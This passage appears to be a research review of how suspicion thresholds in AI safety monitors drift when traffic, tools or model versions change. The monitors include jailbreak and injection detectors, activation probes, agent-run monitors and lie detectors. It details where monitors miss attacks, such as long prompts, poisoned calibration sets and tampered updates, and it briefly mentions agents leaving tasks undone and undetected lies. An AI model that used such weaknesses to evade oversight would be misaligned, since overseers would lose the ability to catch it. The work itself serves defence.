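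Kalan and colleagues also propose a procedure that combines source data with labeled cases from the target. Their bound on the target's false-positive rate is the intended limit plus a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of target cases from the protected class, so halving the margin takes four times as many cases. They tested the procedure on heavy-rain detection with a 10% limit, using data from one location and only 40 cases of each class from a new one. On one dataset, the procedure stayed close to the limit, while a classifier trained only on the new location exceeded it by more and missed more heavy rain. On a second dataset, the other location's data didn't help, and the procedure did about as well as using the new data alone. To use this procedure, a monitor would need runs from the changed setting that someone has established to be honest.

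Without new honest runs, theory can still bound the false-positive rate, but the bound is usually not useful. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that the loss in a conformal guarantee is at most this distance. For honest scores that rise by 0.5, the distance is about 0.20, so the bound allows a false-positive rate of up to 21%, while the actual rate is 3.4%. According to the paper, the distance is also impractical to estimate without knowing the two densities, so an operator would rarely have even this loose bound.

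Gradual and sudden changes have different consequences. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026), which studies a method that updates its scoring rule as data arrive, proves a bound that depends on the average distance between past cases and the new one, so a few outdated cases do little harm if most of the rest are close. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives cases less weight the older they are, which keeps the loss small if the distribution moves slowly. After an abrupt change, the loss is small only once plenty of new data have arrived. A new model version may well be an abrupt change. If so, the baseline is least reliable just after the release.

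### Weighted conformal p-values

If only the mix of known tasks has changed, the stored honest runs still contain the right information, but in the wrong proportions. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe as some groups becoming more or less common while the relationship within each group stays fixed. The correction weights each stored run by its task's current share of runs divided by that task's share of the calibration set. When tasks A and B go from 90% and 10% of runs to half each, a task A run gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a task B run gets 0.5/0.1, or 5.

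Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, give a weighted p-value for scores where higher means more suspicious. In simplified notation:

p = (w_new + Σ wᵢ, summed over stored runs with sᵢ ≥ s_new) / (w_new + Σ wᵢ, summed over all stored runs)

Here wᵢ and sᵢ are the weight and score of stored run i, and w_new and s_new are those of the new run. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. Suppose a calibration set of 900 task A runs and 100 task B runs contains ten that score higher than a new task B run, four from A and six from B. The ordinary p-value is 11/1,001, or 0.011. The weighted one is 37.2/1,005, or 0.037, so scores this high are about three times as common under the new mix as in the calibration set.

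In Lee and colleagues' example, developers might collect harmless prompts from a selected group of people, whose prompts differ from those of general users. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, use the example of normal financial transactions, where an analyst might include extra female users to balance a reference set. They prove that with the correct weights, a normal case still has at most a 1% chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less.

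Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, show how much correct weights can help. They built prediction intervals for the noise made by aircraft wing sections, aiming to contain 90% of the measurements. Without a shift, the intervals contained 90.2% on average over 5,000 random splits of the data. When the researchers resampled the test cases to favor certain measurement conditions, the figure fell to 82.2%, so the share of measurements outside the intervals nearly doubled. Weighting brought the figure back to 90.8%. The researchers had created the shift themselves, so they knew the exact weights. An operator would usually have to estimate them, and Hennhöfer and colleagues note that exact validity then no longer holds automatically.

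Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of honest run that occurs now must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration set. A new tool can break this condition. If no stored run could make network requests, the weight for runs that make them has a zero denominator, and reweighting the stored runs cannot show how the monitor scores honest network requests. The other requirement is that honest runs of a given kind score as they did before. A new model version that behaves differently on every task violates it, even if the tasks and their proportions stay the same.

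Jin and Candès show that when there are many flags at once, weights can destroy the kind of dependence between p-values that the proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure relies on. They developed a replacement with its own proof. In their outlier simulations, Benjamini-Hochberg still kept false discoveries within the limit, so the loss of its proof may matter more in theory than in practice.

### When a few runs carry most of the weight

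Even with some overlap, a weighted calibration set can behave like a much smaller one. A common approximation for its effective size, which Tibshirani and colleagues use, is:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

After weighting, the 1,000 runs in the task-mix example have an effective size of about 360. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs had come from task B and it now made up half of the traffic, each of those 10 would have a weight of 50, and the effective size would be about 40.

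The smallest possible p-value for a new run is its own weight divided by the total weight. For a task B run in the second case, that is 50/1,050, or 0.048, so a rule that flags p-values of 0.01 or less could never flag a task B run, however far it outscored the stored runs. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, call this resolution collapse. The standard remedy multiplies the new run's weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1, which allows smaller p-values. The rule would then have about a 21% chance of flagging a task B run that outscored every stored run, depending entirely on the random draw.

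Hennhöfer and Preisach compared weighted and unweighted methods on nine anomaly-detection datasets, with a 10% limit on the expected share of false flags. On a breast-cancer dataset with 178 training records, the unweighted method found 28% of the anomalies on average and the weighted one found none. With randomization, the unweighted method found 44% and the weighted one found 9%, but about 17% of the unweighted method's flags were false, which is over the limit. Their own method, which fits a smooth curve to the weighted scores, found 35% on the same dataset, but it gives up the exact guarantee for small samples. On a dataset of chemical compounds with 1,482 training records, every method found all the anomalies. The researchers split the data at random, so there was probably little real shift to correct, and the comparison mostly measures how much weighting reduces detection.

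Hennhöfer and Preisach's way of estimating the weights can also make anomalies harder to detect. They trained a classifier to tell calibration cases from new ones and gave more weight to cases that looked new. An anomaly can look new simply because it is an anomaly. It then gets a large weight, and since its own weight is in the numerator of its p-value, it looks less suspicious. They cap extreme weights, which limits the effect. But an operator who estimates weights from unlabeled traffic faces the identification problem again, because the weights can adjust for misbehavior as if it were a change in honest work.

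## Experiments in which the tasks or traffic change

Statistical theory can explain why a stored threshold fails when honest work changes, but measuring how far real scores move takes experiments. Researchers usually set a threshold on one collection of harmless cases and apply it unchanged to another. Because they know every case is harmless, they can count every flag as a false alarm and don't have to tell drift from misbehavior. Most of these experiments score single prompts or short texts, and only a few score whole runs.

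### Prompts from real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested five jailbreak detectors on four chat models (two versions of Llama, plus Mistral and Vicuna). Four of the detectors (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) use a model's internal activity. The fifth measures only how improbable a prompt's wording is. For each of the 20 pairs of detector and model, they used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. They then applied the threshold to 500 harmless prompts from each of two collections of real users' messages, ToxicChat and WildChat.

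On ToxicChat, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the model, which is 2.3 to 5.4 times the target. The highest rate for any pair was 30.4%, for GradSafe on Mistral. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 pairs exceeded the target, most of them by far. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 barely exceeded it, flagging 26 prompts (5.2%) where the target allows 25.

Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that with only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could plausibly push a realized rate up to about 9%. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 pairs were above that. To test whether the size of the calibration set was to blame, they recalibrated MTK on samples of ToxicChat prompts no larger than the Dolly set. Its false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the problem was the source of the calibration prompts rather than their number. Removing WildChat prompts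 with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

Part of the explanation is specific to MTK and the linear probe. Both use Dolly prompts among their harmless reference examples, so other Dolly prompts get low scores, and a threshold calibrated on them is too low for prompts from other sources. The calibration set excluded the exact reference prompts, but the remaining Dolly prompts were similar enough to cause this problem. This can't fully explain the result, because the detector that uses only wording has no such reference examples and still exceeded the target on all four models.

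The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, whose false-positive rate fell to 2.6% on ToxicChat and 1.6% on WildChat. These low rates mean that the Dolly threshold was too strict for real users' prompts. The detector caught 3.7% of attack prompts at that threshold and 9.4% after the researchers recalibrated it on ToxicChat. Even with a better threshold, it was a poor detector for this model, with an AUROC of 0.63.

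For the other pairs, recalibration raised the threshold and lowered detection rates. On Llama-2, it reduced MTK's false-positive rate on ToxicChat from 23.6% to 5.4%, but average detection across twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. For GradSafe on Mistral, detection fell from 75.4% to 35.0%. The results from curated prompts suggested that MTK would catch nearly every attack at a 5% false-positive rate, but no threshold achieved this on real traffic. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, none of the four internal detectors averaged above 41.6% detection on any model.

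### Longer prompts and conversations

Real traffic also differs from test prompts in length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that use the internal activity of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They took harmless coding requests from users and added public code until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. These requests came from the short test prompts, so comparing the long and short versions comes close to isolating the effect of length.

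The researchers used short prompts to choose each threshold, minimizing a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. They set no target false-positive rate, but most probes flagged about 1% of short coding prompts or fewer. The table shows four probe designs, which differ mainly in how they combine token scores into one score for the prompt. The first four columns of figures are false-positive rates.

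| How the probe combines token scores | Short coding prompts | Long coding prompts | Short security questions | Security conversations | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 99.1% |
| Highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 1.7% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximums | 1.12% | 82.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average in a ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 3.0% |

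The first three probes perform almost identically on short coding prompts but very differently on long ones. A maximum can rise but never fall as a prompt gets longer, just as a longer run is more likely to be flagged when a single suspicious step is enough. A few harmful sentences hardly change an average over 900,000 tokens, so the first probe, which uses an average, raised very few false alarms on long prompts but also missed nearly every attack in them. An operator who checked only the false-positive rate would have chosen this probe as the best one for long prompts.

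The 82.1% figure may not be typical of that probe design. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and reported the one that did best on validation data. Results for probes that use maximums varied a lot between starting points.

The last two false-positive columns give rates for single harmless questions about security and for harmless multi-turn conversations about it. The probe that uses the highest moving average had a rate of 16.8% on the questions and 75.4% on the conversations, while the averaging probe's rate was slightly lower on the conversations. The conversation percentages are all multiples of 1/61, so there were probably only 61 conversations, and the smaller differences in that column mean little.

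### What agents read and write

An agent's tools return records, lists and confirmations that look quite different from a user's prompt. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors that screen such text for instructions planted by an attacker. To get tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, without using a language model. Liu ran the detectors at their default thresholds, which nobody had calibrated for these texts.

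The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs. Because an agent reads several outputs per task, 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks would have had at least one false alarm. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. Another detector, PIGuard, gave a score of 1.00 to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

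Other detectors showed the opposite pattern. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of a mix of web pages, emails and software documentation, but only 0.9% of AgentDojo outputs and none from τ-bench. Liu found that detectors with relatively high false-positive rates on one of these agent benchmarks tended to have them on the other, whereas rates on ordinary text did not predict rates on the benchmarks well. But a detector's rates on the two benchmarks could still differ greatly. Prismor flagged 6.5% of outputs on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench, so a threshold acceptable for the first agent would have been useless for the second.

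*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* describes a detector, DonkeyRail, that compares an email agent's reply with the emails the agent has retrieved and flags close matches, since a planted instruction can spread when an agent copies it. But users also have good reasons to ask for copying. The experiment gave two models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol, equal numbers of four kinds of legitimate request: acknowledge a message, quote a record word for word, paraphrase it, or reuse it as a template. The table shows how many of the 48 replies to each kind of request passed a completion check, and how many the detector flagged at its default threshold.

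| Request | Luna completed | Luna flagged | Sol completed | Sol flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | 48 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Quote | 22 | 37 | 47 | 48 |
| Paraphrase | 44 | 2 | 47 | 2 |
| Reuse template | 8 | 31 | 46 | 48 |
| Total of 192 | 122 | 70 | 188 | 98 |

Sol did what users asked more often than Luna and was flagged more often as a result. Every quotation or template reply that fully reproduced the requested text was flagged, 30 from Luna and 93 from Sol. Luna's 28 unflagged quotation and template replies all failed the completion check. The check is strict, so some may have failed only because of formatting, but Luna's lower false-positive rate came largely from doing the tasks less well. The totals also depend on the mix of requests, since half called for copying and an agent that only acknowledged messages would have had no false alarms.

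The experiment then calibrated a threshold for each model on 192 other legitimate replies. The rule put the threshold just above the fourth-highest score, so it allowed at most three alerts on those replies. Neither model produced any, so the four highest scores must have been tied for each. On the 192 test replies, the calibrated thresholds flagged 15 from Luna (7.8%) and 69 from Sol (35.9%). In a separate set of trials, 19 of Luna's replies had passed a planted instruction on to later agents. The default threshold caught 11 of these, and the calibrated threshold caught one.

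Both the wording of the requests and the format of the records changed between the calibration and test replies, so the experiment can't show which change caused the failure. An earlier version used the same three request templates in both sets. Its calibrated threshold raised no false alarms but also caught none of the 13 replies that mattered.

The calibration set was also effectively smaller than 192 replies, because they came from only 24 request templates. If 192 independent replies produce no alerts, an operator can be 95% confident that the true alert rate is below about 1.6%. If only the 24 templates count as independent, that limit rises to about 12%. Luna's 7.8% is below this limit, so having too few templates might explain it, but Sol's 35.9% is much too high for that explanation.

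### Whole runs on different kinds of task

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, come closer to measuring an honest baseline. In their monitor, RGE, a language model classifies each step of a run by whether it fits the agent's assigned role, serves the user's goal and rests on evidence, and fixed rules turn these classifications into a score. The researchers used the same settings on three benchmarks, which cover desktop software, questions about company filings, and searches of clinical records. Claude Opus 4.6 produced all the runs, which averaged about eight steps. In 80 of them it stayed within the assigned task, so those runs were honest as far as an outside observer can tell.

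When the small model Qwen3.5-9B did the classification, RGE flagged 1 of 24 harmless desktop runs, 1 of 26 harmless runs on filings and none of 30 on clinical records. With GPT-4o, it flagged none of the 80. These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. A monitor that flags none of 24 independent runs could still have a false-positive rate of nearly 12%, and flagging none of 80 rules out only rates above about 3.7%.

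One reason for the steadiness may be that RGE scores a run against the task the user assigned. He et al. tested this by leaving harmless runs unchanged but replacing each task description with one from a different task. The mismatched versions scored higher than the originals almost every time, with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on each benchmark.

The detection rate varied much more between benchmarks than the false-positive rate did. Some of the bad runs looked like careful work but left part of the task undone or continued after it was finished. With GPT-4o, RGE caught 30 of 31 such runs on the desktop benchmark, 1 of 26 on filings and 1 of 30 on clinical records. He and colleagues attribute the difference to how tasks end, since one can usually see when a desktop task is complete but not when a reading task is. The honest baseline barely changed between benchmarks, so an operator who monitored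 only false alarms would not have noticed that RGE was missing nearly all of these runs on filings and clinical records.

He and colleagues also ran four existing monitors on the same runs with their default settings. MAS-Shield, which they adapted from a system for protecting teams of agents, flagged 96.6% of harmless runs. It flags a run if any step looks unsafe, so a false-alarm rate of about 35% per step would produce that result in eight-step runs if steps were independent. The other three monitors flagged at most 1% of harmless runs, but they missed most of the bad runs, and one, AgentSpec, detected none. Nobody had calibrated any of these monitors on one benchmark before moving it to another, so the comparison is better evidence about default settings than about baseline drift.

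The mix of honest runs matters even when the benchmark stays the same. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that check an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken control of it. The runs were synthetic, and the harmless ones included "hard negatives", which resemble attacks. When 2% of runs were attacks, between 3.9% and 11.7% of one detector's flags were correct, depending only on how many of the harmless runs were hard negatives. The attacks and the threshold stayed the same, so the false-positive rate must have more than tripled between the easiest mix and the hardest.

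*RSI Control* (2026) reports that one monitor gave harmless agent runs an average suspicion score of 45 in one stage of AI development work, compared with 7 to 18 in each of the other stages.

### New tools

There seems to be no published experiment that adds a tool, keeps the model and tasks fixed, and measures how the scores of honest runs change. The closest ones also change something else, or change only the information the monitor has about the tools. Of the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only one lists replacing tools as a test condition. It replaced 20% of the tools, and only for harmless traffic.

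Abbasi and colleagues found that detectors worked well on tasks they had not seen in training but badly with unseen tools, for which thresholds set on the training data failed. To create unseen tools, however, they held out a whole domain, such as banking or email, so the agent's work changed too. One of their detectors converts each step's text, including the tool's name, into a numerical representation that can handle unfamiliar names. Its threshold also moved, which shows that a change of domain can upset a threshold even when unfamiliar names are not the problem.

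A second test left the runs unchanged but hid some of the tool names from the detectors. Once the detectors recognized fewer than about half of the tool calls, the detectors that had ranked best began to rank worst. One detector, for example, treats every unfamiliar tool as the same "unknown" input, which has an arbitrary effect on the score because it never occurred in training. Hiding some names at random during training largely solved this problem. The test isolates the effect of unfamiliar tool names, but an agent with a new tool may also act differently, which can disturb scores in a way the test does not cover.

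Changes in behavior could greatly affect a monitor that has learned what normal runs look like. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector of failures in teams of agents. The detector learns from logs of normal runs to reconstruct features such as tool uses, time taken and token counts, and it treats a run it reconstructs badly as an anomaly. A new tool might change all three features in honest runs, which could then look anomalous although nothing was wrong.

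Researchers could directly test the effect of adding a tool by giving one model the same tasks with and without it and scoring both sets of runs with the same monitor. They would need to include runs in which the model never calls the tool, because having it available might still change how the model plans.

### From prompts to honest runs

Stored thresholds probably fail for honest runs too, but the direction of the failure is hard to predict. Most of the measured rates rose, though HiddenDetect's fell on Mistral, Qualifire Sentinel's on tool outputs, and the averaging probe's on long prompts. Where rates fell, a safety margin against extra false alarms would have led to even more missed attacks.

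A change in the false-alarm rate measured on prompts can't be applied directly to whole runs. Suppose a new kind of work raises the false-alarm rate per step from 0.1% to 0.3%. If steps are independent and a single false alarm flags the whole run, the share of honest runs flagged rises from 5% to 14% for 50-step runs and from 39% to 78% for 500-step runs. The same change would affect a monitor that averages over the run quite differently. The experiments on prompts don't show which result is closer to what an operator would see.

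The quotation requests are the best small-scale example of honest work that resembles misbehavior. If longer tasks also call for honest actions that resemble misbehavior, the false-positive rate could rise just because a model completes more of those tasks.

Testing this on whole runs would take much larger samples than anyone has used. For a 1% target with 95% confidence, each kind of task would need at least 299 independent honest runs, but He and colleagues had between 24 and 30.

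## Experiments in which the model changes

Researchers can test the effect of a new model version more easily than that of a new task, because they can give the old and new models identical inputs. Shire and Kim did this with harmless prompts rather than honest runs.

### An old probe on a new model

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers. Shire and Kim's probe averages these lists over the prompt at one layer, multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. They trained it to score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones and picked the layer where it separated the two best. They then set a threshold that flagged 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts.

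The researchers tested 16 updates to openly available models of up to 9 billion parameters, two of them on a second dataset, for 18 comparisons in total. The first nine comparisons start from a base model, which predicts text but has not been trained as an assistant, and eight of them end with a chat model. The other nine mostly go from one chat model to another. After each update, the researchers kept the same probe and threshold, ran the same harmless prompts through the new model and measured the false-positive rate again. They repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the prompts into calibration and test sets.

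An update counts as damaging if the false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. In the first group, the rate doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second group, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The table shows eight of the 18 comparisons. The upper four use one dataset and the lower four use another, so detection rates are comparable only within each half of the table.

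| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
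| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B chat to Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B chat to Qwen2.5-7B chat | 1.0 | 74.3% | 69.7% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, both chat | 1.2 | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, so 10,000 harmless prompts would produce about 1,500 false alarms instead of 100. The ratio in the table isn't exactly 15 because it is an average over the splits. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and no other comparison had a larger change. Detection doubled because harmful prompts also scored higher on the new model.

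The Mistral chat update went the other way. False alarms almost disappeared and the detection rate halved.

The eight-in-nine figure is probably too pessimistic for someone moving from one chat model to the next. In the first group, the researchers gave chat models plain text without the formatting they normally receive. The lower half of the table is closer to ordinary use, and two of its four releases barely changed the rate. The Llama release also changed the default text placed before each prompt, so the new weights may not explain all of the rise in its rate. Four later training steps within two other model families changed the rate by at most 22%.

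### Why the false-positive rate moves

Shire and Kim account for most of the change with two numbers, the mean and standard deviation of harmless prompts' scores. They took each old score, shifted and stretched it to match the new mean and spread, and counted how many of the results reached the old threshold:

adjusted score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation on the old model, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those on the new one. In the earlier bell-curve example, if the mean rose by 0.5 and the standard deviation rose to 1.2, a 1% false-positive rate would become 6.4%, much higher than either change would produce alone.

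For the second group, the researchers recorded their predictions about this method before they had any scores. The method came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 cases, where a case is one update at one layer. Shifting the scores without stretching them came that close in 73.0%. Many of the cases were easy to get right because the scores hardly moved. Among the 22 cases where they moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the method came that close in 77% and shifting alone did in 41%. The method uses scores from the new model, so it can explain a change but can't forecast one.

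The updates preserved the information that the probe uses. When the researchers trained a new probe on each updated model, its AUROC was typically only 0.002 higher than the old probe's.

A smaller experiment suggests that safety training moves the scores more than other training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral base model on general instructions and, separately, on data about safe and unsafe answers. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times the target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. About 4% of the shift in the safety-trained model's internal activity lay along the direction the probe measures, compared with about 0.1% of a smaller shift in the model trained on general data. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts toward the side the probe treats as harmful, though they haven't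 shown that this causes the higher false-positive rate.

The damage was greatest after 25 training steps and smaller after 100 and 400, although the researchers had expected it to grow with more training. An operator therefore can't assume that a brief fine-tune leaves the threshold valid. Each dataset had only one training run, so the exact pattern may not repeat.

### Three checks after an update

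An operator who has kept the old harmless prompts can run them through the new model and estimate the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim's estimate treats the scores as a bell curve and compares the area above the old threshold T before and after:

estimated ratio = Φ̄((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Φ̄((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

Φ̄(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard normal distribution exceeds z. The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

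The researchers compared this with a check on the ordering of scores and a general test for a shift. The ordering check uses criteria from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) and raises an alarm if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. The general test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, checks whether two sets of scores could have come from the same distribution. The table covers 156 cases from the first group of updates, about 103 of them damaging. It also includes a simple count of stored prompts that reach the old threshold.

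| Check | Damaging cases caught | Harmless cases that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Direct count on stored prompts | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Ordering (AUROC) | 1.9% | 0% |
| General test for a shift | 96.6% | 45.7% |

The general test reacts to changes anywhere in the distribution, including the middle, where they don't affect a 1% threshold. Its false alarms would matter more if damaging updates were less common than in this sample. If 10 of 100 updates were damaging, the general test would raise about 10 correct alarms and 41 false ones, while the estimated rate would give about 9 correct and 9 false.

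Even the direct count makes mistakes, because only about ten of 1,000 harmless prompts score above a 1% threshold, and that number can easily change by chance. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores but relies on the bell-curve assumption. That assumption worked less well when the researchers moved every score up or down by a fixed amount. The check still caught 95% of damaging shifts, but it also flagged 43% of harmless ones, mostly when scores had moved down.

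The ordering check might work better after other kinds of updates. Duan tested probes on two models and found that AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of fine-tuning cases, depending on the method. It fell that far in only 1% to 3% of cases after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split, with standard probes losing roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC (on a 100-point scale) after one model was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests.

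Shire and Kim don't know why AUROC fell so much less on their own fine-tuned models, by a median of about 0.009. One difference is that Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim's average over many tokens. When Shire and Kim tried the last token on their second group, one update lowered AUROC by 0.048, although the same update had slightly raised it with averaging. They also let the layer change in that test, so it can't show whether the choice of tokens explains the difference. Duan also tested more kinds of probe, and those that detect personal information had large drops most often.

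Resetting the threshold can correct a uniform shift in scores, but it can't make harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones again. Across all updates, the detection rate of Duan's harmfulness probe fell by a median of 10 percentage points, even with the threshold reset to give a 1% false-positive rate. An operator therefore needs to check both the false-positive rate and whether harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones.

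### Resetting the threshold

Recalibration worked well in Shire and Kim's first group of updates. They ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each new model and reset the threshold to flag 1% of them. The average false-positive rate on other prompts was then 0.98 to 1.02 times the target. With new harmless prompts from the same source, it was 0.96 to 1.02 times the target.

A single reset is less exact than these averages, which pool many random splits. With 1,000 prompts, the false-positive rate typically misses a 1% target by about a third of a percentage point, as it would with any calibration set of that size. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reset a probe's threshold on 100 harmless prompts after fine-tuning, with a 5% target, and measured false-positive rates between 4% and 9% on other prompts. Chance in choosing the 100 prompts could explain most of that range.

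Resetting the threshold also removes the extra detection that came with the extra false alarms. For Mistral's change from base to chat, detection fell from 79.1% at the old threshold to 35.1% at the new one, slightly below the original model's 39.6%. In most other comparisons in the first group, detection ended close to or above its original level.

An operator without stored prompts might set the threshold to flag a fixed share of live traffic. Shire and Kim found that this works if the share of harmful prompts stays constant. When that share rose from 1% to 5%, detection fell to between 21% and 32%, because the additional harmful prompts pushed the threshold up. Stored prompts have a similar weakness. If 1% of them are harmful because they were mislabeled or planted, detection could fall below 2%.

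Another repair converts the new model's internal activity back into the old model's format, so the operator can keep the old probe and threshold. Duan judged this repair by AUROC and found that it fixed all 111 cases that needed fixing. Shire and Kim instead measured the false-positive rate. With one method of fitting the conversion, the rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 for every update they tried, though AUROC remained good. With a second method, it still missed for 13 of the 27 updates. An operator who uses this repair therefore still has to check the threshold.

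Shire and Kim list 107 predictions that they recorded in their own code repository, usually before they had the results. Sixty-nine held, 24 failed, and the data either failed to support or refuted eight more. The rest had no clear outcome. In at least 16 of the 24 failures, they had predicted a larger effect than they found. For instance, they expected the first conversion method to leave the threshold worse off than no repair for at least four of seven updates, but it did so for none. They expected the second method to miss the target by more than a factor of 1.5 at least six times in nine, but it did so less often on two of the three sets of updates. They also wrongly predicted that no deliberately tampered update could pass both the ordering check and the estimated-rate check.

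### A lie detector that needed no retraining

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found that retraining their lie detector on the changed model made no meaningful difference to how much undetected deception they measured. They trained models with help from a probe that scores responses for deception. Developers used the scores to choose which responses to send to a more expensive reviewer, and the reviews then shaped the model's training. Afterwards, the researchers measured how many of the trained model's responses were deceptive but unflagged, and repeated the measurement with a second probe trained on the new model's internal activity. For Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the two results agreed within the variation between training runs.

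This doesn't contradict Shire and Kim, because nobody in the lie-detector study applied the old probe to the new model's internal activity. To score the new model's responses with the old probe, the researchers ran the text of those responses through the original model. They also trained a second probe on the new model and used it there. Each probe therefore read the kind of internal activity it was trained on.

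The measurements differ too. Hollinsworth and colleagues count undetected lies, and that count depends heavily on how often the model lies. Their evaluation flags a response only if its score is above 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1, and detected lies were generally rare. If 15% of responses were undetected lies and 2% were detected lies, a replacement probe that missed every lie would raise the undetected share only to 17%. Truthful responses aren't counted, so the measurement would not show a change in the false-positive rate.

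Hollinsworth and colleagues' training may also have changed the model less. They limited how far its outputs could move from those of a starting version during reinforcement learning, while turning a base model into a chat model changes it much more. Neither study varied the size of the change in a way that would show how much this contributed.

Their design suggests a way to avoid one kind of drift. If the original model keeps reading the text that each new version writes, changes in the new version's internal activity can't affect the scores. But the operator then has to keep the old model running, and the probe loses access to whatever the new model represents internally but doesn't write down.

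Changes in the text would still affect the scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on responses that mostly came from other models, then used it on text from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model itself. At the settings meant to catch nearly all lies, the detector flagged more than half of truthful responses. When the training and test text both came from the original source, even a threshold that caught every lie flagged only 10.3% of truthful responses. The reading model was the same in both cases. The change of source also made the detector worse at ranking lies above truthful responses, so a new threshold alone would not have fixed the problem.

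### Different outputs from the same prompts

New versions of a model write differently. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave the same 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models. They ran each prompt three to five times and judged the answers mostly by hand. Two models changed the type of error their code raised. Some added explanations although the prompt asked for code only, one wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. Code for databases and logins was more stable than structured data.

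The researchers didn't measure suspicion scores, so their results can't show how far an honest baseline would move. They compared small and large models as well as successive versions, and they give few counts. But their examples are harmless differences of the kind a text monitor might react to, much as DonkeyRail flagged Sol more often than Luna on the same legitimate requests.

### Other models as the baseline

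When a new version has no history of honest runs, an operator could compare it with many other models instead. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, do this with a method from exam design. Each test question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates weak test-takers from strong ones. For a model of ability θ, the chance of passing is:

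P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The questions in the audit are harmful requests, and a model usually passes by refusing. A second statistic measures how well the model's pattern of answers fits its estimated ability. A model gets a low score for an unusual pattern, such as complying with requests that almost every model refuses while refusing requests that most models answer.

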